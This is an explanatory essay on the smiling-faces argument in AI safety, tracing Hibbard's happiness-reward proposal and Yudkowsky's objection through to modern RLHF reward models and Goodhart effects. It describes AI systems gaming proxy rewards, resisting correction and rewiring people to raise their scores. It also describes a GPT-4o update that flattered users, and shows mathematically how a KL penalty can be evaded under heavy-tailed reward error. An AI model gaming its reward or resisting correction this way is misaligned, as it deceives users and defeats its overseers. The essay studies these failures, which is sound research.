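# Misgeneralization and optimization pressure in the smiling-faces argument

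## The proposal to reward detected happiness, and the objection to it

The smiling-faces argument is a thought experiment in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. In it, a machine is rewarded when a learned detector registers human happiness, and it gains the power to produce whatever the detector responds to. In the best-known version, the machine fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley-faces. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the underlying proposal in 2001. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), circulated the objection in draft in 2006 and published it in 2008. The dispute has since gained practical interest because developers train chatbots in a way that resembles Hibbard's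 proposal.

### Hibbard's two steps

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and much more intelligent ones shortly after that. The familiar proposal for keeping such machines safe came from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots obey laws against harming people. Hibbard thought laws would not work because they are always ambiguous and someone has to judge how they apply, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Hibbard instead proposed a two-step plan to give the machines emotions, above all an "unconditional love for all humans".

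Engineers would begin with relatively simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Such a machine is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. People label examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes the sorting rules by hand. The training distribution is the range of cases the examples come from and how often each case occurs. Below, "the recognizer" means the finished happiness classifier.

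The engineers would then hard-wire the recognizer into more complex machines as the source of their reward. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number a system receives for its behavior, and training makes well-rewarded behavior more frequent. Hibbard's machine would get positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy. It would have to learn how to make people happy, but the earlier training would already have determined what counts as happiness. Hibbard added that machines could learn to predict future happiness, much as investors use learning machines to predict prices, and could treat those predictions as values too.

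The passage that Yudkowsky later quoted ends here, just before Hibbard's qualifications. Hibbard also suggested valuing measures of the quality of life, such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing everything to one number, such as average happiness, because a machine might then be reinforced by the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed. He did not say in the column how a machine should combine these values.

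### Yudkowsky's question

The objection appears in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky used Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure, in which code runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmers thought it would. Before the example, he told a story that he noted may be apocryphal. In it, the US Army trains a neural network (a classifier built from many simple adjustable units) to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, but the network learns to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones instead.

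The chapter's next hypothetical is a network that engineers train to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. Would the network put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same category as a smiling human face? And if a superintelligent AI had such a network hard-wired into it, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" The pictures are presumably molecular because smaller pictures use less matter, so more of them fit.

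Yudkowsky put this as a question, and it is worth taking seriously because the AI's situation changes as it becomes more capable. During development, the programmers are smarter than the AI and can change its code. The AI may be able to make people smile only by doing well at the tasks they give it, so everything appears to work. Later, the AI is smarter than its makers and has its own nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. It may then be able to produce objects that score as smiles without pleasing anyone. By that time the programmers probably can't correct it, because an AI with the wrong goals may resist correction, and a superintelligent one would probably succeed.

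Yudkowsky argued that an AI could understand that its makers wanted something else and still pursue the score, unless somebody had designed it to act on that understanding. Programmers do not give the AI its code to review and send back if it is wrong, he wrote, because the code is the AI. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that even simple networks can learn to tell tiny smiley-faces from human faces.

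Yudkowsky was also criticizing more than Hibbard's column. In a June 2006 email to Hibbard, he explained that the book's editors had asked for named proponents, and that Hibbard had published in a journal an idea that others had voiced only in conversation or on mailing lists. In the same email, he described the problem as general to supervised learning (learning from labeled examples) and reinforcement, whatever the algorithm.

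### The same two steps in chatbot training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows the same steps as Hibbard's proposal, with text in place of faces. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT's release. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and RLHF starts with one that developers have already trained to answer questions. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy, meaning the system whose behavior the reward shapes.

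To get a reward, developers first ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, a reason and a new date. The other tells the student to say they were busy, and that professors have to deal with it. The labeler prefers the polite one.

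From many such choices a second network, the reward model, learns to give any prompt and answer a single score. Developers usually tie scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of preference. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

probability that a labeler prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 5 has no meaning by itself.

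The second step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy toward answers that score higher. No person has to read these answers, because the score estimates how a person would judge them. In this respect, the reward model is closer to Hibbard's predicted happiness than to a camera pointed at a smiling user.

| | Hibbard's proposal | Chatbot trained on preferences |
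|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Faces, voices and body language | Pairs of answers, with the preferred one marked |
| Learned measure | Recognizer | Reward model |
| What the score estimates | Whether people are happy | Which answer a labeler would prefer |
| System that learns from the reward | A superintelligent machine | A language model |

The parallel has limits. Developers can stop a training run and replace a reward model that has gone wrong, which the programmers in Yudkowsky's story can no longer do. Lambert points out that RLHF is also only one part of how developers now train a language model after its initial training on text. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers two sources of reward besides trained reward models: fixed rules, which can check an answer's format and correctness, and language models that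 act as judges.

All of these rewards are proxies, measurable scores that stand in for what people value and want the AI to bring about. Developers use proxies because nobody knows how to write that target down.

### Four things that can come apart

Between Hibbard's proxy and the target there are intermediate stages, which the image of a galaxy full of smiley-faces tends to run together. In order, they are:

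the recognizer's score → real smiles → happiness → everything people value

"Smiles" here means all the expressions on Hibbard's list. The distinction between smiles and happiness matters because the two writers described the recognizer differently. Hibbard wanted a machine that recognizes happiness from people's expressions, while Yudkowsky asked about a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones.

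The score stops tracking smiles when something other than a smiling person scores as one. The molecular smiley-face is the standard example, and a photograph or a very lifelike mask might have the same effect on a smaller scale.

A miserable person can still give a real smile, as a shop worker might to a customer. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* describes a case in which an AI has an exact concept of a human smile and uses its powers to wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

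Happiness can also increase at the expense of other things people value. Hibbard warns that average happiness goes up if the unhappy die. The survivors' smiles may all be sincere. Yudkowsky's chapter gives a related example, in which an AI whose goal is to satisfy its programmers might rewrite their brains to make them as satisfied as possible. The programmers would then be content, but they presumably would not have agreed to the procedure beforehand.

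Chatbot training has a chain of the same kind, from the reward model's score to labelers' choices, to users' satisfaction, to what is good for users. In *Lecture 9* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" and opens with a case from April 2025. OpenAI had trained an update of its GPT-4o model partly on a reward model built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This reward model was fairly similar to Hibbard's happiness detector. The updated GPT-4o endorsed nearly anything. When a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, it replied with admiration. Users in comparison tests had preferred the update, and it had scored well on the standard benchmarks, although expert testers had remarked that it "felt off". OpenAI withdrew it within days.

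### Two readings of the objection

On the misgeneralization reading, the smiley-face story is about a classification mistake. The recognizer learned from human faces, and nothing in its training distribution determined how it should classify a molecular picture of one. It happens to classify the picture as a smile, and the AI acts on that classification. On this reading, engineers could fix the problem by improving the recognizer. They could add correctly labeled smiley-faces, masks and other odd cases to the training examples, or find learning methods that extend a category to new cases more like the way people do.

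On the optimization reading, the problem comes from the search. Any fixed score that differs at all from the target will rank some outcomes far higher than people would. A weak system seldom finds those outcomes, but a strong one does because it searches for the highest possible score. How well the recognizer learned its task matters less on this reading, since the search will still find whatever outcome a more accurate score ranks highest. The remedy is to limit how hard the AI pursues the score, or to keep revising the score while the AI learns.

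Lambert's chapter on over-optimization makes a similar distinction for language models. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimized model really does get better at earning the score, but the score diverges from the goal. Overfitting is narrower than the misgeneralization in the smiley-face story, though. The tank network, if it existed, passed its test on a hundred photographs the researchers had held back from training, and failed only when the Pentagon tried it on the Pentagon's own pictures.

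Yudkowsky's text supports both readings because the two changes happen together. An AI that gains the power to rearrange matter can make objects unlike anything in the training examples, and it can also search much further for whatever scores highest. Yudkowsky's 2006 email to Hibbard includes both. He wrote that the young AI gets no correction showing that molecular pictures are not smiles, and that once it is a superintelligence, a vast number of tiny faces far outweighs the programmers' frantic frowns.

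The distinction between misgeneralization and optimization pressure matters for present-day engineering. Developers can train a reward model to resist adversarial inputs, which are inputs found by search that the model scores very differently from how people would judge them. If the smiley-face outcome is a classification error, this training addresses the cause. If the outcome comes from strong search against a fixed score, the training may only move the failure somewhere else.

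## How a recognizer trained on smiles can misjudge cases it never saw

The misgeneralization reading is based on an example small enough to check by hand. Yudkowsky emailed it to Hibbard on 12 June 2006 and reused it with small changes in "Magical Categories" two years later.

### Two labelings that fit the same pictures

In the 2008 version, an AI learns what a smile is from eleven labeled pictures. Three smiles are the positive examples. Four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car are the negative ones. The AI then grows into a superintelligence and meets eleven new things, including two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley-faces. Yudkowsky wrote out two ways of labeling the lot:

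| | Labeling people want | Rival labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Training smiles | + | + |
| Training frowns, cats, boat, car | − | − |
| New smile | + | + |
| New frowns and cats | − | − |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | − | − |
| Molecular smiley-faces | − | + |

The columns differ only in the last row, and no training picture bears on that row. A learning procedure that gets all eleven training pictures right may have learned the rule in either column. Which rule it learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one rule rather than another when both fit the examples. Inductive biases include a preference for simple rules and a network design that responds more readily to edges and shapes than to overall brightness.

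Yudkowsky backed the example with a count. A concept here is any way of dividing all possible images into positives and negatives. For black-and-white images two pixels wide and two pixels high, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible images and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 concepts. If a teacher labels ten of the images, six remain unlabeled, so 2⁶ = 64 concepts fit the labels. Each unlabeled image is positive under 32 of those concepts and negative under the other 32. The labels therefore rule out most concepts but give no information about any unlabeled image.

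An image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A learner with no inductive bias would need a label for every possible image before it could identify the right concept.

The count is correct, but it shows only that labels alone never determine how an unseen case is classified. It applies equally to the smiley-face and the new smile in the table, and nobody doubts that a network can learn to recognize new smiles. Real learning procedures don't treat all the counted concepts as equally likely, and nearly all of those concepts are meaningless groupings of cases that no procedure would ever learn. Whether a real recognizer would classify molecular smiley-faces as smiles is therefore an empirical question about the biases of real learners.

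### Telling apart and classifying

Hibbard replied to the draft chapter that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human. He said this recognizer would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures and should at least be able to make distinctions that are trivial to people.

Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had conflated telling two pictures apart with classifying them. A computer can tell two pictures apart by checking whether their strings of ones and zeros match, which requires only the pictures themselves. Classifying them the way people would requires outside information, because no bit in the file marks a picture as a good example of anything. Any working network can discriminate a smiley-face from a smiling woman, just as it can discriminate two photographs of the same woman, but it may still classify the smiley-face as a smile.

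In the June email, Yudkowsky also reversed the tank story. He imagined engineers who want a detector of cloudy days. They use the same photographs and labels as the Army researchers, with a slightly different learning algorithm, and are dismayed to find that their network has learned to detect tanks. Both networks classify the photographs correctly, and each seems stupid only to someone who wanted it to detect the other thing.

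He added that even a planet-sized network would have learned the weather instead of the tanks from those photographs. That is plausible if the photographs stay the same, since cloud and tank fit the labels equally well whatever the network's size. It is less convincing as a forecast about larger networks, because developers who build them usually also train them on far more varied data.

### The tank story as evidence

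The tank story is probably untrue, as Yudkowsky warned it might be. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects tellings from several decades, found no original source for it. Versions differ on whether the tanks were American or Soviet, and on whether the network detected clouds, shadows, the time of day or the way the film was developed instead of tanks. In a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, one of the earliest printed versions in the collection, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud, the reverse of Yudkowsky's telling.

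Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a system to find tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. By Kanal's account, it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The group's processing also removed the absolute level of brightness from the pictures, which would have left little information about the weather for the system to use.

The most likely origin of the legend is a question from the audience at a talk. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 about a talk in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier, on a network that detected tanks. Fredkin had suggested there that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone checked. In the essay's reconstruction, other people repeated the suggestion until it was treated as a finding, and then added the Pentagon, the second set of photographs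 and the embarrassment.

The legend is therefore worthless as evidence, though the kind of error it describes does occur. The essay cites a 2011 experiment in which Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to find cars in one collection of images and tested it on another. Accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, a large loss, but some of what the classifier had learned still carried over. The essay also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to fail exactly as the legend describes, because developers routinely brighten, darken and crop their training images at random, and usually start from a network already trained on a million or more varied pictures.

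### Hibbard's charge of contradiction

Hibbard's best-known objection is that the smiley-face story contradicts itself. He wrote in his public reply that Yudkowsky assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley-face from a human face.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued about this before, on a mailing list in May 2003. Yudkowsky predicted that both "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" and a pleasure drug would satisfy Hibbard's happiness detector. Hibbard answered that intelligence means having a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of one's actions. He argued that such a model would link human happiness to family life, food, freedom, friends and useful work. A baby, he said, first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and these simple values grow into a rich set of values about her. He added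 that the happiness in his wife's voice pleased him, but his model of the world had never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

This is an attractive picture of how human values develop, but it assumes a learner that extends its early values the way humans do. Even among humans it doesn't always hold, since people who understand what a good life consists of still take drugs that give them pleasure without it.

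Yudkowsky answered in 2006 that people judge stupidity by distance from what they themselves want. The charge of contradiction also fails because of the order of Hibbard's two steps. Engineers finish the recognizer first, and the intelligence that could run a galaxy develops later, in a different part of the machine. That part may accurately represent what a molecular smiley-face is, but this doesn't change the recognizer's score. A machine can therefore combine a brilliant planner with a crude recognizer without contradiction, though it may be bad engineering.

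The part of the objection that survives is Hibbard's forecast that the techniques used to build a superintelligence will also produce excellent recognizers. If he is right, using a crude recognizer would be an avoidable mistake. Yudkowsky had no proof that the forecast was wrong, but he complained, with some justification, that Hibbard could always appeal to a better algorithm without having to show one.

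### Intelligence or friendliness

On 7 June 2006 Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning must lead to "a failure of intelligence" or "a failure of friendliness". The tank network was a failure of intelligence because it failed at its task. Hibbard thought the smiley-face AI was a muddle, because it was intelligent in general but failed absurdly in the one component that recognizes people.

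If the claim was about friendliness, Hibbard wanted it tested against a harder case. In the scenario he described, the AI recognizes humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning as humans change. It counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so it never gains by killing unhappy people. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, and it models what makes each person happy over the long term. Hibbard wrote that defeating a weaker scenario would show only that Yudkowsky needed a weak one for his argument.

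Yudkowsky said his criticism was that reinforcement learning was inadequate for friendliness. He also didn't think it was adequate for intelligence, but he called that a separate disagreement. He dismissed the harder test case as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic and irrelevant to his criticism.

That was a poor answer to a reasonable request. Yudkowsky had said the problem was general, so it should arise in the strong scenario as well as the weak one. The two-dataset argument doesn't apply to the strong one, because Hibbard stipulated a recognizer that classifies people correctly. If it does, the last row of the table comes out as people want. Any remaining failure must have a cause other than misclassification, as when faces are wired into permanent smiles in the 2008 essay.

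### The appeal to consensus

Yudkowsky suggested one correction to the scenario, replacing "recognize as accurately as any human" with "classify in the same way humans do", because the first phrase implies that the right answer is something in the data. Hibbard agreed that the new wording was better and built his next argument on it.

Hibbard wrote on 15 June that people constantly depend on agreeing about classifications, and that this agreement is how they know what others mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. People disagree about ambiguous cases, so no AI will match everybody, but the consensus that a molecular smiley-face is not a human is very clear.

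This is a better argument than the charge of contradiction. Someone who makes it accepts that the pictures don't contain the answer and says where the missing information would come from. Yudkowsky in effect replied to it in his 2008 essay, arguing that people find it obvious that the smiley-face isn't a smile because they know they don't want an AI to fill the galaxy with smiley-faces. Someone whose job is to sort artworks may find it just as obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. What counts as a smile depends on the purpose of the person classifying it, and much of the reasoning behind that judgment goes unnoticed.

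That seems right about smiles but is less convincing about Hibbard's own example, the category "human", because very few purposes would lead anyone to count a cluster of molecules as a person. A more serious limit on the consensus reply is that rewarding agreement teaches an AI only about the cases someone has judged. The AI still has to extrapolate to all other cases, and whether it does so as a human would depends on its inductive bias.

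### Loosemore's version

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore later revised the charge of contradiction so that it no longer depends on whether the AI can tell faces apart. A superintelligent AI would know that its reasoning is fallible, because its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to break off searches for lack of time. Suppose it concludes that human happiness requires smiley-faces everywhere, and its programmers protest. To carry on, it must treat this conclusion as beyond question despite knowing that any of its conclusions could be wrong. Loosemore called the unstated assumption that it would do so the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He also doubted that such a machine could have become superintelligent, since it would presumably have been ignoring inconvenient evidence throughout its development.

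Loosemore also suggested code that makes the AI check with its programmers before it acts. Yudkowsky had approved of that idea in 2011 but repeated his chapter's warning that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that has to check before acting would not check before the rewiring. The answer depends on how the designers rank the two instructions.

A commenter under the essay identified a problem with Loosemore's argument about fallibility. The AI maximizes whatever its code tells it to, and, as Yudkowsky had argued, learning that its makers had something else in mind gives it no reason to stop. It has not reasoned badly, because its prediction that smiley-faces will score highly is true, however often the AI doubts and rechecks it. Loosemore's objection has force against a machine that aims at human happiness and has inferred that smiley-faces are a form of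 it. But the machine in Hibbard's 2001 column is rewarded by the recognizer's output, so it has no such inference to doubt.

### The same disagreement in current reward models

Part of Hibbard's forecast has come true, since any current chatbot can explain that a microscopic smiley-face is not a happy person. But a network that contains this knowledge may still assign the wrong reward score to a strange input.

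Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, come close to running the two-dataset argument as an experiment. They compared two ways of getting a reward out of the same language model. For any prompt x and answer y, a language model computes a long list of numbers, h(x, y), which tends to be similar for texts that mean similar things. An explicit reward model, the common kind, multiplies these numbers by learned weights u and adds up the results:

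r(x, y) = u · h(x, y).

An implicit reward model has no such weights. Its reward is a measure of how much more probable the answer has become in the course of training, where π is the model's probability now, π₀ its probability at the start, and β a fixed scale:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The team trained both kinds of reward model from the same starting models, with the same data and objective. Each prompt was a question about whether the model agreed with some statement. The team wrote four answers agreeing, which they marked as preferred, and four disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank every training pair correctly, and also ranked the same answers correctly on new prompts.

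Then the researchers reworded the answers. The explicit models still got 100% of the pairs right, while the implicit models got about 2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models were getting almost every new pair backwards. These figures are averages over four small language models, each trained three times.

The team also worked out why. Training an explicit model on one answer raises the score of other answers whose lists of numbers are similar, whatever words they contain. Training an implicit model raises the probability of particular words, which can lower the probability of other words that would fit in the same place. Synonyms of the trained words may therefore score lower after training.

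The two learners agree on everything in training and disagree about nearly everything afterwards, as Yudkowsky's table allows. But the ordinary design made no errors, as Hibbard would have predicted. The task was also very easy. When the team trained the models on a large collection of general chat and tested them on paraphrased or translated answers, the explicit models also lost some accuracy, though they stayed ahead of the implicit ones. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better, so the bias that helped the explicit models with reworded answers gave them no advantage on new subjects.

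### How much accuracy reward models lose

Ordinary reward models perform moderately worse under larger shifts. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used six collections of human or AI preferences, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each reward model on one collection, then tested it on unseen examples from that collection and on the other two collections of the same type. They mainly wanted to know whether a large model can learn from a small model's judgments, so they compared a large model trained on a small model's labels with one trained on the original labels.

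With the simplest method, the large model fell 1.0 point short of this comparison on the collection it had trained on and 6.4 points short on the others, so testing it only on the first collection would have missed most of the problem. About 5.2 of the 6.4 points come from the change of collection, and a model with the original labels loses them too. Imperfect labels account for only 1.15 points.

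Some of those 5.2 points may come from differences between labelers rather than errors of generalization. The collections differ in their prompts and writing styles, but also in the labelers' instructions and preferences. If two groups of labelers disagree, a reward model that has perfectly learned the first group's preferences will score lower on the second group's labels. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes.

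Smaller departures from the training data reduce accuracy less. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports on a reward model that ranked 72.3% of pairs correctly when both prompts and answers resembled its training data. Replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered this to 65.7%, while translating the prompts into other languages lowered it only to 70.3%.

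Reward models also have trouble when somebody wants something unusual. *RMGAP* (2026) takes four answers to the same request, each in a different style, and has a language model write a prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation that would work with teenagers at a community safety workshop. A good reward model should rank the answers differently when the prompt changes. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent open model, ranked 70% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

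The closest analogue to Hibbard's camera is a reward model that scores robots from images. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trained one on a set of tasks that included opening a drawer, then tested it on attempts to close one. Its accuracy at comparing pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.51. Much of the drop came from random movements, which the model rewarded even though they deserved almost nothing. On expert demonstrations, the agreement between its ranking and the true one fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72 (1 is perfect). The training set was small, so the result is weak evidence of how a large vision model would behave. But it does show that a model can score drawer opening very well without having learned much about closing.

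### Cues that come along with quality

Losses like these often come from cues that accompanied good answers in training but have little to do with quality. Length is the most studied of these cues. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) examines how reward varies with the length of preferred answers to mathematics problems. The scores of ordinary reward models varied considerably and tended to drop for long answers. A model designed to separate quality from incidental features gave nearly the same average score at every length, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

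Researchers also create tank stories on purpose, so that they know the misleading cue. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds the phrase "Yes, you are right." to as many as 40% of the answers in a training set, which makes flattery a strong but unreliable sign of a good answer. The 2026 work on mathematics uses a similar test, in which the phrase appears before both preferred and rejected answers and so carries no information.

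A cue is not always clearly misleading, however. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward rises with length when the extra words contain real information, and that the rise levels off after roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Some of the preference for longer answers is therefore justified, and developers who try to remove it can overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds such an overcorrection in several reward models trained to have no length bias. Deciding how much weight length deserves requires knowing what readers want from an answer, which is Yudkowsky's point about the Mona Lisa applied to a more ordinary case.

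### What the reading predicts, and what would help

Suppose that nobody is trying to get a high score, and the recognizer simply judges whatever comes along. If a fraction q of its inputs are of an unfamiliar kind, then

overall error = (1 − q) × error on familiar inputs + q × error on unfamiliar inputs.

The reward model from the survey is wrong on 27.7% of familiar pairs and 34.3% of pairs with scrambled words. If one pair in a hundred is scrambled, the overall error is 27.8%, and it would be only 28.4% even if the model got every scrambled pair wrong. The misgeneralization reading by itself thus predicts errors in proportion to how often strange inputs turn up, so a recognizer that wrongly accepts molecular smiley-faces does no damage if nobody makes them. It also predicts errors in both directions, so a recognizer might miss the smile of someone with facial paralysis as easily as it accepts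 a drawing.

Adding a few molecular smiley-faces with the correct label to the training data would rule out the right-hand column of the table, and Hibbard was correct that even simple networks could learn from them. But somebody has to think of each kind of case beforehand. Yudkowsky called the problem "unpatchable" rather than unsolvable because he thought there might be deep solutions, but that a list of exceptions would not be one.

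A better inductive bias would cover cases nobody had listed, and there has been real progress on this since 2008. The explicit reward models in the rewording experiment did well because earlier training on a great deal of text had given them a sense of what sentences mean. Le and colleagues tried to preserve that sense by adding a training penalty whenever the model's internal numbers moved far from their starting values. In one setting, this raised the large model's lead over its small teacher on an unfamiliar collection from 1.5 points to 8.2. With another family of models and the same two collections, the large model ended up 2.6 points behind its teacher, and no penalty strength the team tried fixed this.

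Neither cure helps where people have not yet formed a judgment. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to withdraw her life support. He wrote that an AI shown any number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece will not learn from them whether withdrawing the support is murder. No one in ancient Greece lived in that condition, so the considerations that divided people over Schiavo would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures.

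## How strong search breaks a fixed measure

A recognizer that judges whatever inputs it happens to receive makes mistakes about as often as strange inputs appear. If a system instead generates many candidate outcomes and keeps the one the recognizer scores highest, selection can turn a very rare mistake into the usual result.

### One outcome in a million

Suppose a proxy scores every outcome correctly except for one in a million. These exceptions are worthless, but they get the top score. Someone who draws a single outcome at random will almost never meet one. Someone who draws n outcomes and keeps the best-scoring one gets a worthless outcome whenever the draws include at least one exception, which happens with probability

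1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

To follow the target as well, suppose the true value of an ordinary outcome is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The best of n ordinary outcomes is then worth n/(n + 1) on average, so the selected outcome is worth (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ × n/(n + 1) on average.

| Outcomes drawn | Chance that the selected one is worthless | Average value of the selected one |
|---|---|---|
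| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.998 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

Selection helps a great deal at first. The average value peaks at about 1,000 draws, and beyond about 693,000 draws it falls below that of an outcome picked at random. The proxy's average error is the same in every row. An engineer who tested the proxy on 1,000 random outcomes would have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong.

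The number of draws is a simple gauge of optimization pressure, or how strongly a process selects outcomes for a high proxy score. A capable AI would not need to draw at random, since it could work out which unusual outcomes score highest and build one, as the AI in Yudkowsky's story does. But an AI that could only produce ordinary outcomes would never reach an exception, no matter how many it tried.

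### Errors in every score

Most real proxies are somewhat wrong about everything, so a second model gives each outcome an error of its own:

proxy score = target value + error.

We assume for now that the error is independent of the target, so knowing how good an outcome is doesn't help predict how wrong its score is.

If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and the same variance, or spread, an outcome with a proxy score of 6 has a target value of 3 on average, because two equally variable quantities contribute equally to their sum. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 1,000 random outcomes has a proxy score of about 4.6 and a target value of about 2.3. For the best of a million, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4. The gap between the score and the target value grows, but the target value also keeps rising, so searching harder for a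 high score still gives better results even though the proxy is wrong about practically every outcome.

That depends on large errors becoming rare quickly. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and a light tail otherwise. Human height has a light tail, and two people whose heights add up to four meters are probably both very tall. Wealth has a heavy tail. If two people's fortunes add up to two billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

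A small example shows how the tail of the error affects selection. Half of all answers are good (value 1) and half are bad (value 0). Someone keeps only the answers that score above a threshold t. To pass, a good answer needs an error above t − 1, and a bad answer needs an error above t. If the error is heavy-tailed and exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1, the share of good answers among those kept is t² / (t² + (t − 1)²). The table compares this share with the share under a normal error with standard deviation 1.

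| Threshold | Good answers kept, normal error | Good answers kept, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 55% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50.5% |

With the heavy tail, an error above 99 is hardly more common than an error above 100, so good answers are barely more likely than others to pass the highest threshold. The share of good answers among those selected ends up close to the original 50%.

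*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the results in both columns. If the error has a heavy tail and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average target value among outcomes above the threshold approaches the average across all outcomes as the threshold rises. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the target has no upper limit, the average target value above the threshold rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for errors that follow a power law, such as 1/x². When the error's tail is thicker than the target's, among the top scores, higher scores go with lower target values.

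Even so, an independent error can't push the average of the kept outcomes below the ordinary average, because a better outcome always needs a smaller error to pass the same threshold. Heavy-tailed errors can make a search useless, but they don't explain how it could make the world worse, as happens in the smiley-face story.

Errors that depend on the target can do more damage, even without heavy tails. The one-in-a-million proxy overrates only worthless outcomes, and enough selection gives worse results than a random draw. In a milder example from Kwa and colleagues, the target is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outcomes within one standard deviation of the average get a normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. The score is therefore right on average at every level of quality. But an outcome with no error must be ten standard deviations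 above average to score 10, while a mediocre one needs an error of about 9, which is only four and a half standard deviations of the error. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to mediocre outcomes. As the threshold for selection rises, the score grows without limit while the average target value approaches 1, because the better of these mediocre outcomes need smaller errors and so pass more often. Kwa and colleagues conclude instead that the gain in the target vanishes.

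*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a common safeguard, the KL penalty, can fail when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep a policy near its starting point. With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can produce outcomes with an enormous error t about c/t of the time. Its average reward then rises by about c, while its KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. Because c can be any size, the policy can reach any average score with almost no penalty and without improving the target.

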